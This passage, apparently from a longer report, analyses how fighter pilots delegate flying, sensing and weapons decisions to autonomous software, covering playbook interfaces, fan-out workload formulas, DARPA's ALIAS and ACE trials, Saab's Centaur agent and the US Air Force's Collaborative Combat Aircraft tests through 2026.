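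Pilots in the fighter work still wanted the option of assigning specific tasks to specific aircraft during the mission, especially when less was going on. This suggests that they accepted broad delegation partly because they were busy. If so, a system that accepts only mission orders prevents pilots from assigning individual tasks even when they have time to do so. The U.S. Air Force has described a more flexible arrangement as its goal, in which control of tasks, subsystems and even whole vehicles passes back and forth between people and software as circumstances change.

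### Calling a play

Christopher Miller, who had worked on the helicopter associate, and his colleagues developed a related method called the "playbook". The name comes from American football, where a team practises set moves and the quarterback starts one by calling its name. A play here is a named template for a task, with the goal, the usual steps and the permitted variations already worked out.

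A pilot with four uncrewed aircraft might use a play called "watch the bridge" like this:

1. The pilot calls the play and points to the bridge.
2. The pilot adds whatever conditions matter, such as "use two aircraft" or "stay west of the river", and leaves the rest open.
3. Planning software works out routes, sensor settings and timing that meet the conditions, or reports that it can't.
4. The pilot accepts the plan or changes a condition.
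5. The aircraft carry out the plan and adjust it within the conditions the pilot set.

A level of autonomy determines who approves an action, while a play defines what the action is for and how far it may vary. The two can be combined. For example, the play might let the aircraft change their orbits automatically but require consent before either leaves the bridge. The pilot can also choose how much to specify each time, from a single word to a full list of waypoints, which would give the Munich pilots the closer control they wanted when they had time for it.

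A pilot who calls a play deliberately names the task, which is much clearer evidence of what the pilot wants than a turn to the west, which the Pilot's Associate could take as acceptance of a plan. But the pilot may leave out details. If the pilot forgets to rule out crossing a river, the software may route an aircraft across it and still be within its instructions. Plays also work only for situations that someone prepared for, and a pilot with forty plays to remember may use only six.

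### How many aircraft one pilot can direct

Researchers in robotics have a simple formula for how many machines a person can direct. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, presented it at a conference in 2004:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time.

Activity time is how long a robot works usefully after an instruction. Interaction time is how long the person needs to notice that the robot needs attention, recall what it was doing, decide what it should do next and enter the command. If a robot works for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can keep about six going, a fan-out of about six. A car needs steering nearly all the time it is moving, so its fan-out is about one.

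An earlier version, in Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the time for which a person can ignore the robot:

fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) ÷ interaction effort.

The two agree if the robot keeps working while it receives instructions. The researchers switched to activity time because neglect time had led them to expect too much. A robot might be able to run for a minute without help, but people stepped in sooner if they saw it heading for a dead end or didn't trust it.

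Olsen and Wood tested the formula with simulated robots searching a maze. Eight people at a time raced for cash prizes, each with 18 robots and ten targets to find. A "simple" robot stopped at any obstacle, a "bounce" robot tried to get around it, and a "plan" robot planned a path through the area it could sense nearby. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots active at once.

| Robot | Fan-out, 35% of the maze blocked | Fan-out, 22% blocked |
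|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 9.09 |

More capable robots and easier mazes both raised the number. The researchers couldn't measure interaction time directly, because much of it is thinking, so they calculated it from the formula. All three robots had identical controls, so the result should have been the same for each, and in these two tests it was, within statistical error. When they made the screen smaller, the simple robots no longer fitted the pattern, so the formula is only approximate.

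There are other reasons to treat it as an upper estimate. Interaction time tends to rise with the number of robots, since there is more to keep track of. The simulated robots also never crashed, and crashes would have reduced people's trust in them. A high fan-out does not necessarily mean the robots are doing good work. Slowing the simple robots to a third of their top speed raised their fan-out from 0.89 to 2.54, because a slow robot takes longer to hit something.

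A pilot also has an aircraft to fly. If the pilot can spare only a fraction *p* of the time, the number of uncrewed aircraft is at most

*p* × activity time ÷ interaction time.

If the pilot can spare a third of a ten-minute attack, or 200 seconds, and each approval takes five seconds, the pilot can give 40 approvals. The next table assumes that each uncrewed aircraft makes 20 route changes, 12 sensor setting changes, six defensive moves and two weapon releases during the attack, and that designers delegate these in the order listed.

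| Uncrewed aircraft | Approvals available for each | What the pilot can still approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Everything |
| 2 | 20 | Sensors, defences and weapons |
| 4 | 10 | Defences and weapons |
| 8 | 5 | Weapons only |

Unless approvals become quicker or the aircraft do less, giving each pilot two aircraft instead of one means handing some decisions to software, such as the choice of routes. Program designers still have to choose which approvals to hand over first. A similar choice in the Tornado trial left target priorities and weapons with the pilot.

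Five seconds is also a short time to approve an attack. If the pilot needs 30 seconds to study an image and check what else is nearby, two releases take a minute for each aircraft. Three aircraft would then use 180 of the 200 seconds, and eight would need eight minutes. Requiring a person to give informed consent to every shot therefore limits how many armed aircraft that person can direct, at least if they all attack in the same few minutes.

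Requests also tend to arrive together, which creates a problem that averages don't show. If four aircraft detect the same missile site at once and each proposes a turn, a pilot who takes five seconds over each answer can deal with only two before a ten-second time-out. Under veto, the other two turn without review. Adding aircraft can therefore cause some of them to act automatically even though they are still set to veto.

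Designers can save the pilot time by grouping decisions, as in the Tornado trial, where the pilot authorised a coordinated attack. DARPA later pursued group control in a program called CODE. According to Defense Media Network, the aim was to let one person supervise several uncrewed aircraft that find, track and identify targets together, instead of having a pilot and a sensor operator continuously control each aircraft with the support of many analysts. Approving four attacks at once takes less of the pilot's time than approving each separately, but all four targets must be identified correctly. If each identification has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, almost one group in five will contain at least one wrong target.

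## Robot copilots and learned air combat, 2014 to 2026

A pilot can assign tasks to uncrewed aircraft only if each aircraft can fly itself competently, including close to the ground and in combat. From the mid-2010s, DARPA funded two ways to automate this flying. One was a robot copilot that followed rules written by its engineers, and the other was software that learned air combat by trial and error.

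### A copilot under the cabin floor

The robot copilot came from DARPA's Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS) program. Adding automation to an existing military aircraft can cost tens of millions of dollars, according to DARPA. The agency wanted a removable kit that engineers could adapt to many aircraft types. The kit was meant to help fly a whole mission, even if something on the aircraft failed, so that the aircraft could fly with a smaller crew.

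DARPA's *ALIAS Pushes the Envelope on Aircraft Automation* (2016) describes the version of ALIAS built by the helicopter maker Sikorsky. It fitted under the cabin floor of an aeroplane or helicopter and connected to the existing mechanical, electrical and diagnostic systems. Pilots instructed it by swiping and tapping on a tablet, which worked the same way in both kinds of aircraft.

In October 2018 Lieutenant Colonel Carl Ott, an Army test pilot, flew a modified S-76B helicopter with the kit at Fort Eustis in Virginia. He had first used the tablet three days earlier, as DARPA (2018) reports, and had practised the mission in a simulator. The work went roughly like this:

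1. The pilot tapped in a goal, such as taking off, flying to a point or landing near a place on the map.
2. The software planned a path and flew it, using cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to detect wires, towers and vehicles.
3. For a landing, it looked for a safe spot in the area the pilot had chosen. On one approach it adjusted its path to miss a vehicle.
4. The pilot could change the route or suggest a different plan at any time.

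Like CAMA, ALIAS flew the aircraft only when asked, but one request could cover a whole flight. Ott decided where to go, and the software took over part of the planning by choosing the exact route and landing spot, then flew the path.

*DARPA, Army Test Optionally Manned Helicopter (It's Not A.I.)*, from Breaking Defense, reports that, with test pilots aboard, a non-pilot operated the helicopter for almost an hour after 45 minutes of training. This is good evidence that the tablet was easy to use, but it doesn't show that a novice would recognise and reject a bad route.

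Crews could hand over more or fewer tasks from moment to moment, but they could not switch the software off completely the way they could an autopilot. Like Auto GCAS, it kept monitoring even when a pilot was flying by hand, and it could take control if the helicopter was about to crash.

Sikorsky deliberately avoided machine learning. Its engineers wrote "deterministic" software, in which the same input always produces the same output, because they wanted predictable behaviour that they could put through safety certification. The main advantage of hand-written rules is probably that engineers can trace why the helicopter turned left and work out what it would have done if the wire had been ten metres closer. This is much harder with a trained neural network, although engineers can make one deterministic too.

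### The same helicopter with nobody aboard

Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and DARPA Fly OPV Black Hawk With Supervised Autonomy* (March 2021) described a flight in which Sikorsky's chief pilot, with a safety pilot beside him, commanded a Black Hawk by tablet from take-off to landing. The helicopter avoided simulated obstacles. In February 2022, a Black Hawk with the same family of software, which Sikorsky calls MATRIX, flew over Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with nobody aboard.

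The software's job changed little between 2021 and 2022, but a pilot could no longer take the controls. Anyone who wanted to intervene had to send a command from the ground.

DARPA saw the cockpit version partly as preparation for this. Aviation Week's *DARPA Sees Cockpit Assistance Building Pilots' Trust In Autonomy* describes the program as a way to build confidence that would lead to smaller crews. But pilots' trust in a copilot they can overrule may not extend to one they can't.

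By late 2026 the uncrewed Black Hawk was still at the demonstration stage, and its main intended job was carrying cargo. A competitor, Near Earth Autonomy, flew one in Tennessee on 19 November 2026 under an Army initiative. *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (Ryan, 2026) reports that operators sent it commands to hold from more than 45 nautical miles away. It followed the terrain at 300 feet and checked rough landing areas for slopes and other hazards. The company is designing it to carry up to 8,000 pounds without continuous communication with the ground, and plans more demonstrations in 2027.

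Sikorsky is developing MATRIX for firefighting helicopters and plans to put it in an uncrewed cargo aircraft, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Autonomy software to be integrated into uncrewed logistics aircraft*. Aviation Week's *Sikorsky Outlines New Black Hawk Upgrade Plans* lists autonomy software among upgrades meant to keep the Black Hawk in service past 2050.

Cargo was also the job Breaking Defense had picked out in 2018. It expected uncrewed supply runs through friendly airspace, but at least one pilot on any flight with passengers or into combat. Carrying passengers instead of crates makes a crash more serious but does not make the helicopter harder to fly, so better flying software would not remove the reason for keeping a pilot aboard.

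### Learning to dogfight

Nobody can write a complete set of rules for a dogfight, because the right move depends on what the opponent does next. Reinforcement learning works without one. The software starts with a "policy", a function that takes in the current situation and outputs an action. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. After enough simulated fights, the policy may be very good, even though nobody wrote rules for how to fly.

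DARPA tested this approach in the AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in August 2020. Eight teams entered software to fly a simulated F-16 against one opponent. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the entry from Lockheed Martin and the rules of the contest:

- An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide extending from its nose. At 3,000 feet the cone is only about 105 feet across.
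- Damage per second was (3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500, so an aircraft did damage twice as fast at 1,000 feet as at 2,000.
- An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or if it went below 1,000 feet.
- A fight still undecided after 300 seconds was a draw.

Under these rules, a policy that moves the controls at random will hardly ever point within a degree of its opponent and earn a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Lockheed Martin's team therefore added smaller rewards for getting into useful positions, based on its members' knowledge of air combat. It trained three policies with different rewards, then a fourth that picked which of the three should fly at each point in the fight. The flying policies issued stick, rudder and throttle commands 50 times a second.

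This entry beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 and came second overall. The winning entry, from the small company Heron Systems, also beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

These results are one-sided, but the software had advantages it would not have in the air. The simulator supplied the opponent's position, speed and orientation with no sensor error. There was only one other aircraft, and it was always an enemy. The contest also did not delegate weapon release to the software. It scored a hit whenever the aircraft was lined up, so the software never decided to shoot.

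### Why start with dogfights, and how to measure trust

The trials were a low-risk preliminary to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), DARPA's program for putting such software in real fighters. ACE's stated aim was to build trust. Pope and colleagues note that autopilots and terrain avoidance systems in service still ran on fixed rules, and they blame a general lack of trust in AI.

DARPA started with dogfights because human pilots do too, mastering basic manoeuvres against a visible opponent before they escort other aircraft or attack air defences. Dogfights also suit an audience of pilots because they are short, somebody usually wins, and an experienced pilot can see whether a turn was sensible. In a long-range missile fight, a bad choice may not be obvious until minutes later. But pilots may come to trust the software based on a task unlike most of those they would later give it.

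ACE ran a separate experiment to measure trust, since winning fights does not by itself measure it. DARPA described the experiment in 2021. A pilot sat in the back of an L-29 jet trainer and worked on a battle management task while the aircraft went through mock dogfights. A safety pilot in front moved the controls according to cues from the software, so the software seemed to the pilot in the back to be flying. Sensors recorded that pilot's physical responses, and the researchers compared the time the pilot spent looking outside to check on the aircraft with the time spent on the task.

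Where pilots look is better evidence of trust than a questionnaire, since a pilot who says the software is fine but keeps checking it probably doesn't trust it. But if a pilot looks outside 30% of the time on the first flight and 10% on the tenth, the drop might reflect growing trust, a harder task or boredom. It also doesn't show whether the software deserves that trust. To find out, the researchers would need to see whether pilots checked more often when the software was more likely to fail.

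### The X-62A against a crewed F-16

ACE then moved to the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base. Learned software first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA announced the dogfights in April 2024, after 21 test flights, but did not publish who won. The team had started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the software off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights.

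DARPA (2026) says these flights proved that an AI agent could pilot a fighter in a dogfight, which seems right. But without the results, nobody outside the program can tell how the agent compared with the human pilot.

The closest passes also left the safety pilots very little time. If 1,200 mph, or 1,760 feet per second, was the closing speed, then two aircraft on a collision course would have met

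2,000 ÷ 1,760 ≈ 1.1 seconds

later. McDaniel's estimate for a pilot who is already watching closely is about a second. At that distance a safety pilot could not be the main protection against a collision, so the test team needed limits that took effect earlier.

Pilots in mock combat follow training rules, such as a minimum altitude (the floor) and a minimum distance between aircraft. The AlphaDogfight simulator had a floor, but its reward counted only damage and did not penalize near misses. Engineers can apply such rules to a learned policy in several ways. The table's example has a floor of 5,000 feet and a policy that commands a dive through it.

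| Limit | How it works | What happens to the dive |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training | The policy loses reward whenever it breaks the rule | The policy seldom commands it, but nothing prevents it |
| Filter | Separate software checks each command before it reaches the flight controls | The filter substitutes a shallower dive |
| Disconnect | Separate software monitors the aircraft and cuts off the policy near the limit | A pilot or a simpler autopilot recovers |
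| Safety pilot | A person watches and can take over | The pilot recovers if there is time |

A penalty changes what the policy tends to do, but it guarantees nothing in situations the training didn't cover. A filter or a disconnect works regardless of what the policy has learned, and engineers can test it without understanding the policy. Its reliability depends on correct data and on someone having thought of the right limit.

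The Air Force has continued to work on these outside limits. In April 2026 it put another developer's agent on the X-62A to test safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). Aircraft with nobody aboard will need such rules more than the crewed X-62A does.

### Fighting an opponent the pilot cannot see

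By September 2026, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights, and Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes combat beyond visual range as the next step. DARPA is pursuing this through its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) program, which also aims to have several aircraft fight together.

Sensor errors matter much more at long range. A one-degree error in an opponent's direction misplaces it by 52 feet at 3,000 feet, but by about 0.7 nautical miles at 40 nautical miles. The aircraft may also have to fire before it knows what the opponent is doing, then wait to find out whether the shot was good. This long delay between decision and reward makes learning harder.

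Another X-62A test that April dealt with the sensor problem. An agent flew 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, manoeuvring on live data from an infrared sensor. Earlier tests had relied more on simulated information about the target, and the AlphaDogfight entries had always received the opponent's exact position.

Because AIR needs more aircraft than the single X-62A, the Air Force and DARPA have modified a group of ordinary F-16s under a program called VENOM. The first tests came two years after the modifications began, according to *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026). *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that pilots checked the aircraft in June 2026 and that an AI agent was flying one about a month later. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the AI and can use a switch to change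 between human and AI control. The VENOM kit operates the flight controls and sensors without changing the F-16's core software.

DARPA expects these tests to help pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft, including the CCA. Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* says the tests should grow from one aircraft to several over the next 12 to 24 months. General James Valpiani, who managed AIR until July 2026, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs in real warfare and how far people can trust it.

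### Centaur in the Gripen

On 28 May and 3 June 2025, a year before the VENOM tests, Saab flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter with Centaur, a long-range combat agent from the German company Helsing. According to Helsing (2025), Centaur had full control of the aircraft's manoeuvres once the pilot switched it on. A safety pilot could take back control at any time. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D with a human pilot.

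Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* reports that the team varied the starting speeds, distances and angles, and cut the command links in some runs. Marcus Wandt, the Saab executive and test pilot who flew one of the sorties, said the agent used everything the aircraft could do without exceeding its limits or causing a disconnect. It sometimes maneuvered as if firing a missile and then came back to attack.

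Centaur learned by fighting copies of itself in simulation. Helsing put its experience at about 50 pilot years, gained in a few hours, and Army Recognition reports more than 500,000 simulated flight hours. Those figures agree only if a "pilot year" means flying day and night, since a pilot who flies 200 hours a year would need 2,500 years to reach 500,000 hours.

The Gripen's design made the trial easier to approve. Its mission software is separate from its flight-control software, so engineers could install and change Centaur without recertifying the flight controls. Felstead (2025), in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E*, notes that this separation allowed flights outside military test ranges.

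Centaur told the pilot when to fire but did not do the firing, which counts as advice in the terms used earlier. However, Felstead lists target engagement and missile delivery among the outputs the agent is designed to produce. The pilot's control over firing therefore seems to have been a choice about how to use Centaur, and changing that choice would not require designing a new agent.

Delegating manoeuvring also affects the decision to fire. The agent chooses how close to get and which way the aircraft is pointing when the cue comes. By then, a pilot who is unsure about the target may be within range of the enemy's missiles, where holding fire is dangerous. The pilot still decides whether to fire, but the software has helped determine how risky each choice is.

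| Trial | Manoeuvring | Choosing the target | Releasing a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIAS helicopters, 2018 to 2022 | Automatic, towards a person's goal | Not part of the mission | Not part of the mission |
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Automatic | The rules supplied one opponent | No separate decision |
| X-62A against an F-16, 2023 | Automatic | The test team supplied one opponent | No real weapons |
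| Centaur, 2025 | Automatic | The test team supplied the opponent | The pilot, on the agent's cue, with simulated missiles |
| X-62A against a T-38, 2026 | Automatic | The test team supplied the T-38 | None announced |
| VENOM F-16s, 2026 | Automatic | None announced | None announced |

In all of these trials the software had wide authority over flying, but none tested whether it could pick the right target out of several aircraft when some might be friendly or civilian.

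### What a safety pilot leaves untested

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that they justify delegation. A flight with a safety pilot shows that the software can fly well, but not what would happen without one, because the safety pilot is there to interrupt the worst failures. The test team also chooses the opponent, the weather and the airspace, and can end the test whenever anything looks wrong.

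The number of trials is also small. If software completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. Even if no pilot had to step in during the X-62A's 27 intercepts, the true failure rate could be about one in ten. For Auto GCAS, which performs a much simpler task, the 1,670 automatic recoveries that Shapiro counted lower that limit to about one in 560.

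Defenders of these tests can reply that any responsible team would begin this way, and that Auto GCAS went through the same stage before it entered service. A safety pilot allows the team to try fights that would be too dangerous with an unproven agent alone, and engineers learn something from every takeover. The flights can also justify limited delegation. An air force might let the software fly the manoeuvres while a pilot in the cockpit keeps control of the weapons, much as Saab did.

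Simulation can supply more flight hours. Saab announced in November 2026 that it had been flying its own agents on the Gripen E since 2025, and that a new supercomputer could turn one hour of simulated flight into a billion, up from 1,200. Felstead (2026), in *Saab unveils its AIFPA, working with its own AI agents*, describes how the company tests its agents in degraded conditions and gathers evidence before they fly. This should expose many rare mistakes, but it will not expose errors in the simulator itself, such as a simulated enemy missile that turns too slowly.

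Saab's head of advanced programmes told journalists that only the customer's ability to absorb the company's agents was holding up deployment, which might take "months, or single digits of years", according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026). Saab sells the aircraft, so it has reason to be optimistic. The tasks it mentions include assessing bomb damage, which is far easier to delegate than an attack.

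The defenders' reply works well for manoeuvring with a pilot aboard, but it is weaker when people use the same flights to support wider delegation. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that Frank Kendall, the Air Force Secretary, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while AI flew it at more than 550 mph in pursuit of a crewed jet. Kendall said afterwards that he would trust such software to decide whether to launch weapons. He could have learned a good deal from the flight about how the software handled an aircraft, but the software did not have to decide whether to launch weapons during it.

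## Loyal wingman aircraft in test and exercise, 2015 to 2026

In the X-62A, the VENOM F-16s and the Gripen, a pilot sat ready to switch the software off, but a loyal wingman has no pilot aboard. Developers prepared for uncrewed flight by testing wingman software in crewed jets and then on drones, some of them built for other purposes. A fighter pilot did not direct one of the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft in flight until October 2026.

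### From a modified F-16 to the CCA

In 2015 Lockheed Martin and the Air Force Research Laboratory ran a demonstration called Have Raider, in which an experimental F-16 with a pilot aboard stood in for a drone. Software flew it in formation with a lead aircraft, then flew it out to carry out a ground attack and back into formation. In a second demonstration, which Lockheed Martin announced in April 2017, the software also planned the strike and had to handle new threats, equipment failures and a lost radio link.

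The laboratory also wanted airframes cheap enough to risk losing. Kratos, an American drone maker, first flew its XQ-58A Valkyrie in March 2019. The laboratory's Skyborg program then set out to build a single software package that could fly drones from different manufacturers, called the Autonomy Core System. The software first flew on 29 April 2021, on a small Kratos jet called the UTAP-22 Mako, for two hours and ten minutes. It followed navigation commands and kept the aircraft within its limits and inside geofences, which are boundaries drawn on a digital map. People monitored the flight from the ground and from another aircraft. In June the same software flew the MQ-20 Avenger, a larger jet from General Atomics, and in October it coordinated two MQ-20s in flight.

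These tasks were simpler than Have Raider's strike missions, but Skyborg showed that the Air Force could move the same software from one company's aircraft to another's, which the CCA program later relied on.

Boeing developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a purpose-built wingman, in Australia with the Royal Australian Air Force. On its first flight, in February 2021, it took off by itself and flew a set route while a test pilot monitored it from a ground station. In June 2025 an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar aircraft, directed two MQ-28s and a simulated third against an airborne target. The operator worked at a console in the cabin and was not also flying the E-7A.

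The US Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril in April 2024 to build the first CCAs. The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A in October, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. The Air Force has since ordered both into production, as the FQ-42 Vengeance and FQ-44 Fury, and expects them to enter service around the end of the decade.

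### Who supplies the software

A CCA's flight software keeps the aircraft stable and moves its control surfaces and throttle. Its mission autonomy decides how to carry out a task. If a pilot orders a patrol, the work divides roughly like this:

1. The mission autonomy chooses a route around the patrol area, a speed and a direction for the sensors.
2. It sends the next point, altitude and speed to the flight software.
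3. The flight software checks that the aircraft can do this safely, then flies it.
4. The flight software reports position and fuel, and the mission autonomy adjusts the route.

The Air Force buys flight software and mission autonomy software from different companies. General Atomics and Anduril supply the aircraft with their flight software. Collins Aerospace supplies Sidekick, the mission autonomy software for the YFQ-42A. Military Times (2026) reports that on its first semi-autonomous flight the aircraft carried out commands from a ground operator for more than four hours. Shield AI supplies the other mission autonomy package, Hivemind, first for the YFQ-44A. Singsit (2026), in *Shield AI joins USAF CCA programme as mission autonomy provider*, reported the company's selection that February, and Halldale's *Air Force Awards Contract for Autonomous Aircraft Software* describes a later contract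 to use Hivemind in the program.

The packages connect to the aircraft through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a set of Air Force-owned rules for how mission autonomy and an aircraft exchange messages. Without common rules, engineers would have to connect each package to each type of aircraft separately, so four packages and five types of aircraft would need 20 connections. With them, each package and each type of aircraft needs only one connection, for a total of nine.

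This lets the Air Force replace a mission autonomy supplier without buying new aircraft, or use one autonomy package on several aircraft types. The Air Force can also change tactics without modifying the flight software, much as Saab could change Centaur without recertifying the Gripen's flight controls.

The rules standardise messages, though, and two packages can respond differently to the same message. Suppose an unknown aircraft appears 30 miles from a patrol. One package might report it and stay on its route, while the other might turn to get a better look, and both would have obeyed the order to patrol. If the Air Force replaced the first package with the second, the pilot would give the same orders through the same screen, but the wingman would have gained the authority to leave its route. A test of whether the new package works with the aircraft could easily miss this change, because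 nothing would have failed.

### What developers handed over, and when

The table gives dated examples of each kind of task that software has performed on wingmen and their stand-ins.

| Task | Date | Aircraft | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi on command | October 2020 | MQ-28 | Boeing |
| Take-off and a set route | February 2021 | MQ-28 | Boeing |
| Take-off, a set route and landing | October 2025 | YFQ-44A | Anduril |
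| Route flying on commands from the ground | Reported February 2026 | YFQ-42A | Military Times |
| Formation with a crewed leader | 2015 | Experimental F-16, pilot aboard | Lockheed Martin |
| Coordinated flight by two drones | October 2021 | MQ-20 | US Air Force |
| Formation of several CCAs | 26 October 2026 | CCAs | Shield AI |
| Using its own sensors to make decisions | February 2026 | MQ-20 | General Atomics |
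| A mock mission ordered from a fighter | 21 October 2025 | MQ-20 | General Atomics |
| Tactical tasks ordered from a fighter | Early October 2026 | YFQ-44A | US Air Force |

Part of this order was unavoidable, since an aircraft has to take off before it can patrol. But automating take-off was a choice, since crews on the ground have flown older drones off the runway by hand. Anduril said that nobody on the ground flew the YFQ-44A with a stick and throttle, even on its first flight. A person monitored it and could order it to return.

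The rest of the dates do not show a steady progression from easy tasks to hard ones. Software flew the F-16 in formation and on a strike in 2015, six years before the MQ-28 first flew, because a pilot aboard could handle everything else. Among the CCAs, a fighter pilot gave one aircraft combat tasks about three weeks before Shield AI reported a formation of several. The order probably depended as much on which aircraft and radios were ready as on what people were willing to delegate.

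Sensor tasks are the hardest to put a date on. General Atomics' president said the MQ-20's autonomy used onboard sensors to make "independent decisions", according to Defense One (2026). That could mean anything from following a target with a camera to deciding which aircraft to investigate. In November 2026 the Air Force reported that the XQ-67A, which General Atomics originally built to carry sensors ahead of fighters, had flown over the Nevada range. The flight was meant to test how such aircraft work in teams, according to *AFRL, ACC fly XQ-67A drone to test autonomous teaming* (Singsit, 2026).

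Other countries have published less about who decides what. The Turkish company Baykar announced in December 2025 that two of its Kızılelma jets had flown in close formation autonomously. Software handled the formation flying, but the announcement leaves open who would choose the jets' tactics. China has shown combat drones flying with its crewed fighters, including the J-20, without explaining which decisions the fighter's crew makes. In Europe, Helsing and Saab's account of Centaur is unusually clear about who decides what, but Centaur flew in a crewed aircraft.

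### An F-22 pilot directs a YFQ-44A

The October 2026 test followed two rehearsals with the MQ-20. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reports that on 21 October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 over the Nevada Test and Training Range. General Atomics paid for the flight, and new radios linked the two aircraft. Lockheed Martin (2025), which built the F-22, said the pilot sent "control directions" through an open interface in the cockpit.

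The second rehearsal, in February 2026, used a different interface and let the pilot give a wider range of orders. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) lists tactical manoeuvres, waypoint changes, combat air patrols and simulated engagements. The drone and the pilot also exchanged messages about these tasks.

Both CCAs flew beside crewed fighters that summer, which let the crews see how the drones behaved nearby. Flying together did not mean that the fighters' pilots were in charge of the drones. *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) and *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) both treat true teaming as still to come.

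In early October an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, quotes the Air Force as saying that the pilot issued "high-level tactical directives". According to Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, the drone's autonomy software interpreted and executed these directives in real time, performing manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The pilot therefore chose the tasks but left the software to decide how to carry them out.

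How much authority the software had depends on the directives, which neither account lists. They could have been like the orders in the February test. The next table shows how the division of authority might change with each kind of directive.

| Order | The pilot decides | The software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Turn west | Direction | How steeply to bank |
| Go to this point | Destination | Path and speed |
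| Patrol this area | Area | Route, when to turn, where to point the sensors |
| Engage that aircraft, in simulation | Target | Approach, distance and position for the shot |

Any of the last three could count as a high-level directive. The pilot gains most from the patrol. If each leg takes four minutes, a half-hour patrol needs seven turns. A pilot who gives headings has to remember all seven while doing other work, but ordering a patrol takes a single command, after which the pilot can look away.

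In the simulated engagement, as with Centaur, the software's choice of position would affect the risk of holding fire. The published accounts omit whether the YFQ-44A needed approval for anything after receiving a directive, whether someone on the ground could take over, and how often the pilot had to correct it. A pilot who issued five directives and then corrected three would have had a very different workload from one who issued five and left the drone alone, but both flights could produce the same announcement.

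The Air Force plans to use data from the test for further software integration and development testing. The 422nd Test and Evaluation Squadron took part, along with the F-22 program office and the unit responsible for CCA software and teaming. The Air Force has named the F-22 as the first fighter that will control CCAs, so the test used the intended pairing of aircraft.

### Formations and Emerald Flag

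Hivemind flew several CCAs together, on 26 October according to Shield AI (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that the aircraft also carried out tactics against other aircraft beyond visual range.

Software controlling several wingmen has to make choices that don't arise with one. It may have to decide which aircraft goes first and which uses its radar, since using radar reveals an aircraft's position. Three of the four drones in the 2007 Tornado trial were simulated, but the 2026 flight put at least two real CCAs in the same airspace, where a spacing mistake could cause a collision. The 2026 flight is less useful as evidence on tactical authority, because Shield AI was reporting on its own product and the published summary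 leaves out who picked the opponents or approved the tactics.

Large exercises could provide better evidence. The Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit has already flown the YFQ-44A at Edwards, in an exercise that put operational airmen alongside test crews. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says the sorties refined procedures for deploying and sustaining CCAs in a contested environment. Although the exercise tested logistics more than delegation, it let people who had not built the aircraft operate it.

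Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, reported in September that CCAs would take part in Emerald Flag, a test exercise that brings together many kinds of aircraft and data networks. It would be their first large exercise and a new opportunity to test how they work with crewed aircraft. The Air Force had published no results by early December 2026. The most useful results would be how many times pilots overruled a CCA, how many requests went unanswered, and how both numbers changed when the airspace became crowded. One-to-one flights on a quiet range reveal very little about these.

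Both types had fired a missile in weapons tests by 1 December, when DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reported that a validation event would follow that month.

### Too much information for one pilot

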